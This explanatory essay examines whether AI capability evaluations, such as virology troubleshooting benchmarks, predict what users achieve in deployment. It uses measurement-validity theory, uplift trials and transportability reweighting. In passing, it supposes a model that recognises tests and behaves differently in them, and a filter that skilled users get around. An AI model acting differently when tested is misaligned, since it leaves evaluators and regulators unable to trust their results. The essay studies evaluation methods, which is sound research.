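# Whether valid AI capability evaluations generalise to deployment populations

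## Two kinds of validity and the steps from score to outcome

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, alone or with tools. Developers and governments use these tests to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so in practice they treat a score as a forecast about people who have not used the model yet. Two kinds of validity affect how good that forecast is. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended attribute, which psychologists call the construct. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, treatments, outcomes and times. A test with high construct validity can still predict deployment outcomes poorly.

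In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored above the average human baseline of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the people with models finished the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The people with models did tend to get further before they stopped.

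These results are compatible because a person at the bench needs more than correct answers to troubleshooting questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a closely related test, the Virology Capabilities Test, does not measure whether the model would help with something harmful, whether anyone succeeds in the laboratory, or how much the model improves a user's experiments. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks do not show whether a novice can get the expert answer out of the model.

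Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or cyberattacks. Evaluators cannot responsibly test the harm itself, so they test something related but safer and draw conclusions about the harm from the results. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

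The score also depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or practice to get a model to show an ability it has. A low score may therefore reflect too little effort by the evaluators rather than a lack of ability. Because performance shifts with the prompt and the choice of examples, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability.

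### The four validities

The psychologist Donald Campbell separated internal from external validity in 1957. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), Campbell and Stanley put the distinction as two questions for people running experiments in schools: did the treatment make a difference in this particular experiment, and to what populations, settings, treatments and measurements does the effect extend? Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded the scheme to four validities in 1979. Shadish, Cook and Campbell gave it its current form in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002), which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI. The trial with novices shows what each of the four covers.

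- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome go together, and how strongly. Four people out of 77 finished with models and five out of 76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the completion figures alone cannot tell a steep fall from more than a doubling.
- Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. Assignment by lot removes most rival explanations, though people can still break the rules. Four members of the internet-only group reported occasional use of AI tools; leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.
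- Construct validity concerns the labels, and Shadish and colleagues apply it to people, settings and treatments as well as to the outcome measure. Half of the "novices" came from biological fields, while 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience. One can argue about whether "novice" is the right word without mentioning the effect of the models at all.
- External validity concerns whether the causal relationship would hold under other conditions, such as with trained biologists, or over a year instead of eight weeks.

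In this tradition, validity is a property of an inference, not of a test or method. "A valid benchmark" is shorthand for a benchmark whose scores support a particular interpretation. Shadish and colleagues give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the researchers about when to start and stop. The horse did tap the right answers, but it was a mistake to infer from them that he could do arithmetic.

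Writers on AI do not always use these terms this way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses "internal validity" for the match between a score and the ability behind it, which is construct validity in Campbell's scheme. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) counts the prediction of deployment performance as evidence for construct validity. Shadish and colleagues apply "external validity" only to causal relationships, which a benchmark score with nothing to compare it to does not express, but AI evaluators use the term for any result that someone applies to a new setting. This wider use seems harmless as long as nobody mistakes a score for a causal effect.

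Identifying the construct correctly sometimes helps with prediction. Medicine has a well-developed theory of chemotherapy, so once a new drug is classified as one, doctors can predict many of its effects before anyone tests it, including hair loss, nausea and longer survival in patients with few tumour cells. Shadish and colleagues judge that in most other fields construct validity gives only weak evidence about external validity. AI evaluation looks like one of those fields, since nobody has a theory for predicting a beginner's chance of keeping cells alive from a model's troubleshooting skill.

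### Uplift and randomised trials

Uplift is the change in what people achieve because they have access to a model, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. For one person it is a difference between two outcomes:

uplift = Y(with the model) − Y(without the model)

A person cannot have the model and lack it at the same time, so nobody can observe both of that person's outcomes. A randomised controlled trial instead assigns people to the two conditions by chance. Apart from access to the model, the groups then differ only by luck. The difference between their average outcomes estimates the average uplift, but it does not show which individuals gained.

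Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift, the UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human involved. A reader who mistakes OpenAI's usage for either of the others will badly misjudge the danger.

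The same guidelines offer a template for a well-scoped claim, which names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. For the novice trial, the claim would be roughly that, among 153 people, mostly undergraduates, access to models from three developers lowered completion of the core laboratory steps by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (with a very wide margin of error) compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks in 2025. The claim should also include the setting, a fully equipped laboratory with nobody to ask for help.

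### From a score to an outcome

Several distinct quantities lie between a benchmark score and any harm or benefit, and they do not all belong to the same thing.

| Quantity | What it describes | In the virology case |
|---|---|---|
| Score | the model on fixed questions | share of troubleshooting questions it answers correctly |
| Ability | the model on any question of that kind | skill at troubleshooting virology experiments |
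| Product performance | the model with its tools, limits and safeguards | what the released assistant tells a user |
| Assisted performance | a person using the product | whether that person grows the cells or makes the virus |
| Population average | a defined group of users | how often they succeed with the model and without it |
| Outcome in the world | everyone affected | infections caused or prevented |

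Inferring ability from a score requires construct validity. A model may answer wrongly because of poor elicitation or correctly because it cheated. When a model takes the virology test with a browser, OpenAI guards against cheating by blocking certain websites and manually reviewing any run that a classifier flags. Every model in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* beat the human baseline on virology troubleshooting, but all scored below the median expert's 42% on 108 open-ended questions about errors in published protocols. Both tests measure "troubleshooting", so the choice of questions can change how models appear to compare with people.

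The step from the model's ability to the product needs external validity over treatments and settings, because the treatment changes. A company may connect the model to search, cap how long it works or add a filter against dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, and the ordinary product might have given their participants less help. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* uses a cap on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to show that the same limit can threaten different kinds of validity depending on the claim. The cap makes the measurement invalid if the claim is about what the model can do at its best. If the claim is about one combination of model, software and budget, the cap belongs in the test, and a problem arises only when someone applies the result to a setup with a different budget.

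Researchers have to observe people using the product to learn what they achieve with it, because further tests of the product alone won't show this. To call the result uplift, they also need a comparison. This raises questions of internal validity and statistical conclusion validity, as well as new questions about constructs, because the outcome is now a flask of living cells instead of a correct answer. The user also now has to do the elicitation. In the novice trial, people obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and reagents.

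Generalising from the people in a trial to a population average requires external validity over persons, and usually over times, because models and users' skill with them both change. The last step, to harm or benefit, requires external validity over outcomes and predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome outside the test. For example, someone who can complete a laboratory exercise may still be unable to cause an outbreak. For misuse, the average may also be the wrong measure, because a model that greatly helps one determined attacker and does nothing for 99,999 other people has an average uplift close to zero.

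### The same population or a different one

Generalising from a sample to its population is a statistical problem with a known solution. If researchers draw people at random from a list of the population and then assign them at random to conditions, the average effect in the sample will match the average among the people they did not draw, within sampling error. Most experiments include only the random assignment. Shadish and colleagues strongly recommend random sampling wherever it is feasible but concede that it rarely is. Studies of dangerous capabilities face a further obstacle because no list of would-be attackers exists.

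Trials rely on volunteers. Campbell and Stanley imagine a researcher whom nine school systems turn down before a tenth agrees. The tenth almost certainly has higher morale and less fear of inspection. The higher morale doesn't matter if it raises the results of treated and untreated pupils equally, but it does if the treatment works better where morale is high. Morale is then an effect modifier, a feature of people or settings that changes the size of an effect.

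Sampling does not help when the population of interest is different from the one studied. Shadish and colleagues take the case of Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families. Suppose an experiment in Memphis in the 1980s measured its effect on the later reading scores of poor African American children. Someone now wants to know whether a programme with partly overlapping goals would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas. The people, setting, treatment, outcome and time are all different. A biosecurity official has much the same problem when using the novice trial to assess the risk from a trained person with a newer model and months to work towards a real pathogen. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to state which populations and deployment settings their results represent poorly, so that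 such officials at least know how far they are extrapolating.

Campbell and Stanley hold that logic alone never justifies generalising beyond the conditions of an experiment. Strictly speaking, an experiment establishes its effect only for people of the same age, intelligence and region as its subjects, and at the same barometric pressure. Researchers ignore barometric pressure because experience has taught them which factors tend to interact. Someone experimenting on iron bars has to consider their orientation in the magnetic field but can safely weigh them beforehand. With schoolchildren, the magnetic field is safe to ignore, but a test beforehand may change how they respond to the lesson. AI evaluators have had little time to build up this kind of knowledge, and the models keep changing while they do it.

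Researchers must also decide how much an effect may change before the generalisation counts as a failure. Shadish and colleagues favour a lenient standard, under which a result generalises if the effect keeps the same direction, partly because policymakers mostly fear a treatment that helps in one place and hurts in another. They reserve the stricter standard, that the effect stays the same size, for cases where small differences matter a lot, such as when the outcome is death. Dangerous capabilities surely belong with those cases. Knowing that a model helps attackers at least slightly in every population would settle very little about whether to release it, because that decision depends on how much it helps.

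## Whether construct validity already includes generalisation

Whether a valid evaluation can fail to generalise depends partly on what "valid" means. Suppose a virology test accurately measures a model's troubleshooting skill and the model scores well, but novices who use the model do no better in the laboratory than novices who don't. Some measurement theorists would call the test valid and say that people had inferred too much from the result. Others would say that nobody had shown the test to be valid for predicting how much the model helps novices.

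The dispute comes from educational and psychological testing. In 1921 a committee of American education researchers defined the problem of validity as determining what a test measures. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word ‘validity’*, describe how the profession soon extended the word to cover prediction, some theorists later extended it to cover the social consequences of testing as well, and others now want to return to the original definition. Newton and Shaw see no sign of the profession converging.

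### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed construct validity for tests that have no accepted outcome to check them against. An employer who tests job applicants with blocks can check whether high scorers become good workers, and doesn't need to know what the test measures. A psychologist who wants to measure anxiety can't check a test this way because no single outcome counts as anxiety.

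They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and settling the dispute requires further evidence. In the example, scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition seems a poor explanation.

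Cronbach and Meehl call the system of such relations a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. Each law connects constructs to each other, constructs to observable things, or observable things to each other. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. Learning more about a construct such as anxiety means adding laws or making existing ones more precise.

Generalisation matters a great deal on this account, because people who use tests need constructs to predict new situations. A counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in circumstances for which nobody has computed a correlation, and so relies on general knowledge about a construct such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl also explain when this is reasonable. Strong's Vocational Interest Blank is a questionnaire that scores interest in different occupations separately. Students with high engineering scores were mostly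 in engineering careers 19 years later. This result alone is weak evidence that the other scores predict careers, since interest in engineering may settle earlier than interest in art. But if thirty scores had all predicted careers in this way, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

AI evaluators have no comparable record of predicting what novices will do with a model. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theoretical network is wrong, or the study did not test the prediction properly. The virology example rules out the first by assumption. The third could still explain the result of the actual trial with novices, which was too small to rule out a large benefit. If the network is wrong, the error is in the law that a model's troubleshooting skill raises a novice's chance of finishing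 the laboratory work. A researcher could restrict that law to people who can already keep cells alive, but would need new data to test the restricted version. Cronbach and Meehl would not let anyone base a final decision on the test until that evidence exists.

In the prediction studies that Cronbach and Meehl describe, the same people take the test and later supply the outcome. In the virology case, the model takes the test and a person does the laboratory work, which is a further complication that psychologists rarely face. The network therefore also needs laws about people, for example about how well they describe a problem to the model and whether they can carry out its advice.

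### Messick's unified view and Kane's chain of inferences

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, treated nearly every question about a test as a question of construct validity. His 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* distinguishes six aspects of it. The content aspect concerns whether the tasks cover the construct, the substantive aspect whether test-takers use the mental processes the theory describes, and the structural aspect whether the scoring matches the construct's structure. The external aspect concerns correlations with other measures and outcomes, and the consequential aspect the effects of using the scores. The sixth aspect, generalisability, includes whether interpretations hold across population groups, settings and tasks, and here Messick cites Cook and Campbell. His account of construct validity therefore includes much of what Campbell's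 followers call external validity.

Messick treats validity as a property of what scores mean and of the actions they support, so he would not have to call the virology test invalid outright. The evidence could support the interpretation "this model is a skilled troubleshooter" without supporting "this model will get novices through the laboratory work". In his view, general evidence about what a score means may need support from evidence that the test is relevant and useful in the particular setting. Whether score meaning holds across groups and settings is, in Messick's words, a "persistent and perennial empirical question".

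One of his examples shows that accurate measurement and prediction can conflict. A test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose measures knowledge badly because it gives poor readers scores that are too low. But if the job also requires reading, the same flaw is relevant to predicting who will do it well. Similarly, a virology test that gave marks for explaining things in terms a beginner could follow would be a less pure measure of troubleshooting skill, but it might well predict novices' results better.

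Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, keeps the broad scope but divides the reasoning into steps. Evaluators first state the claims they want to base on a score, then examine the support for each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, names four inferences, and *Validation of educational assessments* lists types of evidence for them. The table applies the four inferences to the virology test.

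| Inference | Typical evidence | In the virology case |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | well-tested questions, trained raters | the score reflects which of the model's answers are right |
| Generalisation: from the score to performance across the test's subject | a sampling plan, enough questions, consistent results | the model would do as well on other troubleshooting questions |
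| Extrapolation: from test performance to real life | a realistic test setting | a novice with the model gets further in the laboratory |
| Decision: from the interpretation to an action | the consequences of acting on the score | the developer adds safeguards or delays release |

Kane uses "generalisation" more narrowly than most people do. He means the inference from performance on the test questions to performance on other questions of the same kind, and he calls the inference to real life "extrapolation". In the virology case, the scoring and generalisation inferences hold but extrapolation does not. The developer's decision is therefore unsupported, at least if its only basis was the danger from novices.

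Messick objects that this approach's list of assumptions may be incomplete. He points out that Kane, in analysing a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, never questioned the use of a total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Virology scores have the same problem. A model can earn a high average with excellent answers about cell culture and poor ones about cloning, but an experiment with the wrong DNA sequence will fail however good the advice on growing cells.

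### Narrower definitions

In Campbell's scheme of four validities, the virology test has construct validity, but the inference from it to novices lacks external validity. The measurement specialists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen made a similar argument in 2007, objecting to the treatment of every kind of validity as part of construct validity. They could accept the score as a measure of troubleshooting and treat how well it predicts novices' results as a separate question.

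In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that the term "validation" is applied to two incompatible concerns, the meaning of a score and its use. He would keep "validation" for gathering evidence about meaning and call the defence of a use "justification". A developer could then have a validated virology test but no justification for using it to forecast what novices will achieve.

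Under the narrowest definition, from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Concept of Validity* (2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation research should therefore examine how the attribute produces the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. On this view, the novices' results have no bearing on the test's validity. Newton and Shaw point out that a test can meet this definition and still be biased or unreliable.

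### How AI researchers have taken sides

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, explicitly follow Lissitz and Samuelsen in not putting every kind of validity under construct validity. They distinguish five kinds (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) and treat predictive validity as part of criterion validity. Which kinds matter depends on the claim. If a model solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They also argue that a test which fails to measure reasoning can still support a more modest claim.

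Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, makes the same point with GPQA, a set of 448 science questions. Anthropic presented a score of 87% as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Other people might use the same score to decide whether the model can write a research paper or help with high school homework. Reuel was not convinced even by the claim about reasoning, because the questions are multiple choice and cover only biology, physics and chemistry.

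This approach handles the virology example well, since "answers troubleshooting questions correctly" and "gets novices through the laboratory work" are different claims. But Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate external validity with a move from Olympiad problems to textbook problems in other formats, which still concerns only the model. An evaluator could check that kind of external validity thoroughly without learning anything about users.

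Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the accounts and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Borsboom's definition requires a capability such as reasoning to exist inside the model, but research on models' internal workings has mainly found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition. Messick and Kane avoid that problem, but Freiesleben thinks they give too little help in defining "reasoning". He would start with a theory of how capabilities relate, build benchmarks for the narrow tasks that make up each capability, and combine their scores. Researchers would then check whether reasoning scores rise with working memory, as theory suggests, and are unrelated to emotional intelligence.

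Freiesleben still requires a separate check that a score predicts real outcomes, even when the network is good. He calls this criterion validity. Someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, for example, has to verify that the score correlates with skill at tax forms.

He is also optimistic about building rich networks for language models, because it is much easier to run more benchmarks on one model than to give the same people more tests. That is true for links between model capabilities, but linking a model's capability to a user's success is much harder because it requires trials with people. The trial with novices compared those who had access to models with those who did not, so it could not measure the correlation between models' scores and users' results. For that, researchers would need users' results for many models with different scores.

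Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that every score already depends on a theory of capability, usually one that nobody has stated. Most benchmarks report average accuracy, which assumes that a model's mistakes are random noise around its true ability. Language models also make systematic mistakes, so Jo and Wilson write the result on question *i* as

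φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result and θᵢ the underlying capability on that question. The next terms are shifts caused by the wording of the question (x), settings such as the randomness of the model's output (h), and context such as standing instructions (c). Only εᵢ is random noise.

The study tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the answers under four theories. Average accuracy and item response theory, which takes the difficulty of each question into account, mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when the analysis allowed for errors caused by a lack of world knowledge. So two evaluators can disagree about how capable a model is even when they have the same answers and haven't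 yet considered deployment.

Jo and Wilson discuss the opposing view that benchmarks should simply predict real-world outcomes. They answer that a theory of capability complements such predictions, and they accept that performance in use may be the final test of success. Their equation fits this answer because φ is always the model's result, not the user's, although x could include a user's wording and c could include a long conversation.

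### Arguments for a wide and a narrow definition

The best practical argument for a wide definition is that people treat the word "valid" as permission to act. Shepard argues in *Evaluating Test Validity* that validating a school readiness test requires showing that acting on its scores helps children, and Shepard (2016) argues that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. If a developer announces a valid test of biological capability, officials will probably treat the score as information about risk, so under a narrow definition the announcement can be true and still mislead them.

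This is a strong argument about how developers should report results, but clear labels would address much of the concern. *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), a reply to Lissitz and Samuelsen, accepts that test developers may choose a narrow interpretation of their scores, as long as they label the test accordingly. For example, they could label a test "accuracy on virology troubleshooting questions" but not "biological risk".

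In Cronbach and Meehl's theory, a construct gets its meaning from what it predicts, so it seems that measuring a construct cannot be completely separated from testing its predictions. For example, we would hardly call something a troubleshooting skill if it never helped with any experiment. But this does not mean that every prediction has to succeed. A model's troubleshooting skill might help trained biologists but be useless to people who cannot yet carry out its advice.

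*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) goes further and presents the ability to predict performance on unseen examples as a benefit of measuring capabilities properly. Its method compares the demands of each task with the model's capabilities, which requires high construct validity. The method could plausibly use results on one set of questions to predict performance on another, but it leaves out the demands that laboratory work makes on the person doing it.

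The main reason to keep the definitions narrow is that different faults need different repairs. Evaluators should rewrite bad questions, but better questions won't help if novices cannot use good answers. In that case, someone has to study the novices. Cronbach and Meehl themselves reason this way about a child with an IQ of 135 whose teachers complain that the child is stupid. Psychologists once judged intelligence tests by whether they agreed with teachers. Later they trusted the tests enough to look for other causes of the disagreement, such as the child's personality or study skills.

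Defenders of the wide view can also locate the fault, using Messick's aspects or Kane's inferences, but only because Messick and Kane keep generalisation or extrapolation distinct from the other aspects or inferences. The two views therefore differ less in practice than their language suggests.

An example from Cronbach and Meehl shows why the distinction is needed. They suppose that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they define as unrelated to creativity. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is then irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that partly requires creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. Creativity therefore explains between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation. Evaluators could in principle do the same calculation for troubleshooting skill. Even if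 they found that skill explained all the reliable variation in models' scores, they would still not know how much any of those models helps a novice.

If validity is defined widely enough to include generalisation, valid evaluations generalise by definition, but evaluators then need evidence about novices before they can call a virology test valid for forecasting novices' success. A narrower definition lets them establish validity first, but they still need the same evidence to find out whether the result carries over. Choosing either definition would not have helped anyone predict whether 5% or 50% of the novices with access to models would finish the laboratory work.

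## When a result carries over to another population

Predicting a result for an untested population requires assumptions about how it differs from the population studied. Researchers usually discuss these differences as threats to validity, such as a sample that is too young or too well educated. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked what would have to be true for a result to carry over, and how to calculate the figure for the new population if it does. They call this problem transportability. They suggest it had received so little formal treatment because researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing threats makes a researcher look careful, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

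### Selection diagrams

Their method starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A minimal diagram for a laboratory trial has one arrow from model access to task success and another from user skill to task success. To compare two populations, the researcher turns this into a selection diagram by adding a square for each suspected difference between them, with an arrow from the square to whatever that difference affects.

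Suppose a study recruited mostly skilled people, but most people who will use the released model are unskilled. The researcher marks this difference by drawing a square that points at skill. If the deployment population also has worse equipment, the researcher draws another square that points directly at success, because two equally skilled people from different populations would get different results. Correcting for skill would not correct for the difference in equipment.

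Wherever the researcher leaves out a square, they assume that the two populations work the same way. Someone who knows nothing about the deployment population would have to put a square on every variable, and then no result would carry over. A square that points only at access means that people in one population are less inclined to use the model. This doesn't bias the estimate of what the model does for those who use it, because the experiment assigned access at random.

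An effect is transportable if the diagram, the experiment and observations of the two populations together determine its value in the target population. If two causal models fit all of these but give different values for the target population, the effect is not transportable, and a larger experiment won't help. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether an effect is transportable, given any selection diagram. The procedure takes the diagram as given, but the diagram comes from someone's judgement about the two populations.

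### The reweighting formula

In the simplest case that needs any correction, the populations differ only in their mix of people. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The solution is to take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's age distribution. For uplift, with *z* standing for a type of user, the formula is

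uplift in the target = Σ over *z* of (uplift for type *z* in the study × share of type *z* in the target)

Pearl and Bareinboim write it for the probability of an outcome *y*:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, and do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to *x* rather than observing who chooses it. The uplift is the formula's result with the model minus its result without it.

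The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled users | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Unskilled users | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Study, 80% skilled | 18% | 51% | 33 points |
| Deployment population, 10% skilled | 11% | 19.5% | 8.5 points |

The model adds 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points in the study and 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 points in deployment. If success means growing living cells, and laboratory staff count the cells in the same way for everyone, then the measure is equally valid in both populations and the study contains no error. The 33-point figure is still almost four times too high for the users, although it is correct for the participants.

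Finding the ratio for a target population requires calculating its two success rates first and then dividing. The model multiplies success by about 2.8 in the study and 1.8 in deployment. Averaging the ratios for the two types (3 and 1.5) using the deployment shares gives 1.65, which is wrong.

Researchers can also build a statistical model of how the effect varies between people and use it to predict the effect in the target. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) presents this as the alternative to reweighting the sample. Both methods depend heavily on the participants who resemble the target. If a trial had 153 participants with the invented mix, only about 31 would be unskilled, perhaps 15 of them with access to the AI model, and they would have to represent 90% of the users.

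### What has to be true

The uplift within each type has to be the same in both populations. In terms of the diagram, people of the same type and with the same access to the model should have the same chance of success whichever population they belong to. Defining types by several characteristics (say skill, age and experience with AI) makes this condition more likely to hold than defining them by skill alone, but it leaves fewer participants in each type.

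The characteristics should normally be ones people had before they got the model. Skill at the end of an eight-week trial would be a bad choice, because using the model may have changed it. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a drug that affects heart disease partly by changing cholesterol. Weighting by the target population's existing cholesterol levels gives the wrong answer, because the calculation needs the levels people would have on the drug. Similarly, if an AI model keeps people from giving up, researchers need to know how long the target users would persist with it, which they can hardly find out without letting some of them use it.

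Every type of person in the target population also has to appear in the study, a condition that statisticians call overlap. Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Reweighting those participants can't produce a figure for trained virologists, because the formula requires the uplift for that type, which the trial didn't measure. Researchers could extend a fitted curve to virologists, but the answer would depend on their choice of curve.

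Even with perfect overlap, carrying a result over requires knowing each group's share of the target population. A hospital that gives a model to its own nurses can count them, but the shares are much harder to determine for a general chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that future inputs depend on users' choices, the model's own responses, the interface and the surrounding workflow, and that writing down a probability distribution does not make future interactions follow it. Releasing the model could itself change the shares. If the model makes a laboratory project look feasible, unskilled people who would otherwise never have started it may try.

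Finally, the model, its safeguards and the setting have to match those in deployment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would fail to match even if the software were the same. The comparison group's conditions have to match too. Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries that search engines now show, so their internet-only group had less help than an ordinary person searching the web. Uplift over ordinary search is therefore probably smaller than uplift over that group.

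Changes in safeguards can interact with the mix of users in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer adds a filter which skilled users can get around but unskilled users can't. The uplift for unskilled users falls to zero. In the study, average uplift drops from 33 points to 32, and the filter looks almost useless. In the deployment population it drops from 8.5 points to 4, so the same filter removes more than half of the average uplift. (Whether that is reassuring depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the skilled users, who lose nothing.)

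### Characteristics that nobody measured

If the researchers in the invented study had not recorded skill, they would have had only the average uplift of 33 points, which overstates the uplift in the deployment population by 24.5 points. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) proves that this kind of error is always the product of how strongly the missing characteristic changes the effect and how much its distribution differs between the populations. Here the uplift differs by 35 points between skilled and unskilled users, and the share of skilled users differs by 0.7 between the populations, so the error is 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 points.

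If either quantity is zero, the missing characteristic causes no error. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) similarly attributes the danger to characteristics that both change the effect and influence who is eligible for the experiment. So, as with morale in Campbell and Stanley's schools, a critic who objects that the participants were mostly students also needs some reason to think that a model helps students more, or less, than it helps other people.

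The product is also useful when the characteristic is unknown, because researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if uplift in deployment exceeded 20 points, and the estimate after correcting for skill is 8.5. Some other characteristic would have to account for the remaining 11.5 points. For example, it could add 23 points of uplift and be 50 percentage points more common among the users than among the participants. It would then be about two-thirds as strong as skill, and experts can debate whether a characteristic that strong is likely to have gone unnoticed.

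*Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) addresses cases where researchers did not record the characteristic even in the trial. The missing factor may then be a combination of several traits. Researchers have to guess both quantities in the product, and a sensitivity analysis can show what follows from those guesses but not whether they are good.

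Only a large trial can reliably test for effect modifiers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience in biology changed the effect of models on cell culture, the one task they checked. But their interval ranged from a two-thirds fall in the odds ratio for that effect to a one-third rise with each standard deviation of experience.

### People whom a study cannot recruit

Studies of dangerous capabilities leave out the most important group, because researchers cannot recruit people who want to commit a biological attack and assign half of them to use a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a truly representative sample as "probably impossible". It assumes that most studies will use college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and already familiar with AI systems.

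Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tried to find reasonable stand-ins for attackers. They set a maximum level of expertise for each type of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN) and a minimum for all but nuclear weapons. For biology, participants had to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but not a major or minor in the life sciences. Each participant also received the persona of an attacker, with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive, and wrote an attack plan from that perspective.

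The limits on expertise address one square in the diagram, at least for attackers within those limits. The study deliberately excluded people with a lot of relevant training and, except for nuclear weapons, people with none. The persona seems much less likely to substitute for a motive. A volunteer who plans for a day or two has no reason to spend months on the problem and no fear of arrest. It is also unclear which way this biases the result. A determined attacker might get more out of a model by asking again after every failure, or might have managed with just a search engine.

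Gupta and colleagues used the same basic design for each type of weapon but confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. So there is little basis for applying a result from one type of weapon to another, let alone from a written plan to an attack.

### Scores that mean different things in different groups

The formula assumes that researchers can tell who belongs to which type, and that success means the same thing everywhere. Psychologists call the second condition measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if people who are equal on the attribute can expect equal scores, whatever their group. A test that measures skill well among students can still lack invariance if, for example, it uses terms that self-taught people rarely meet.

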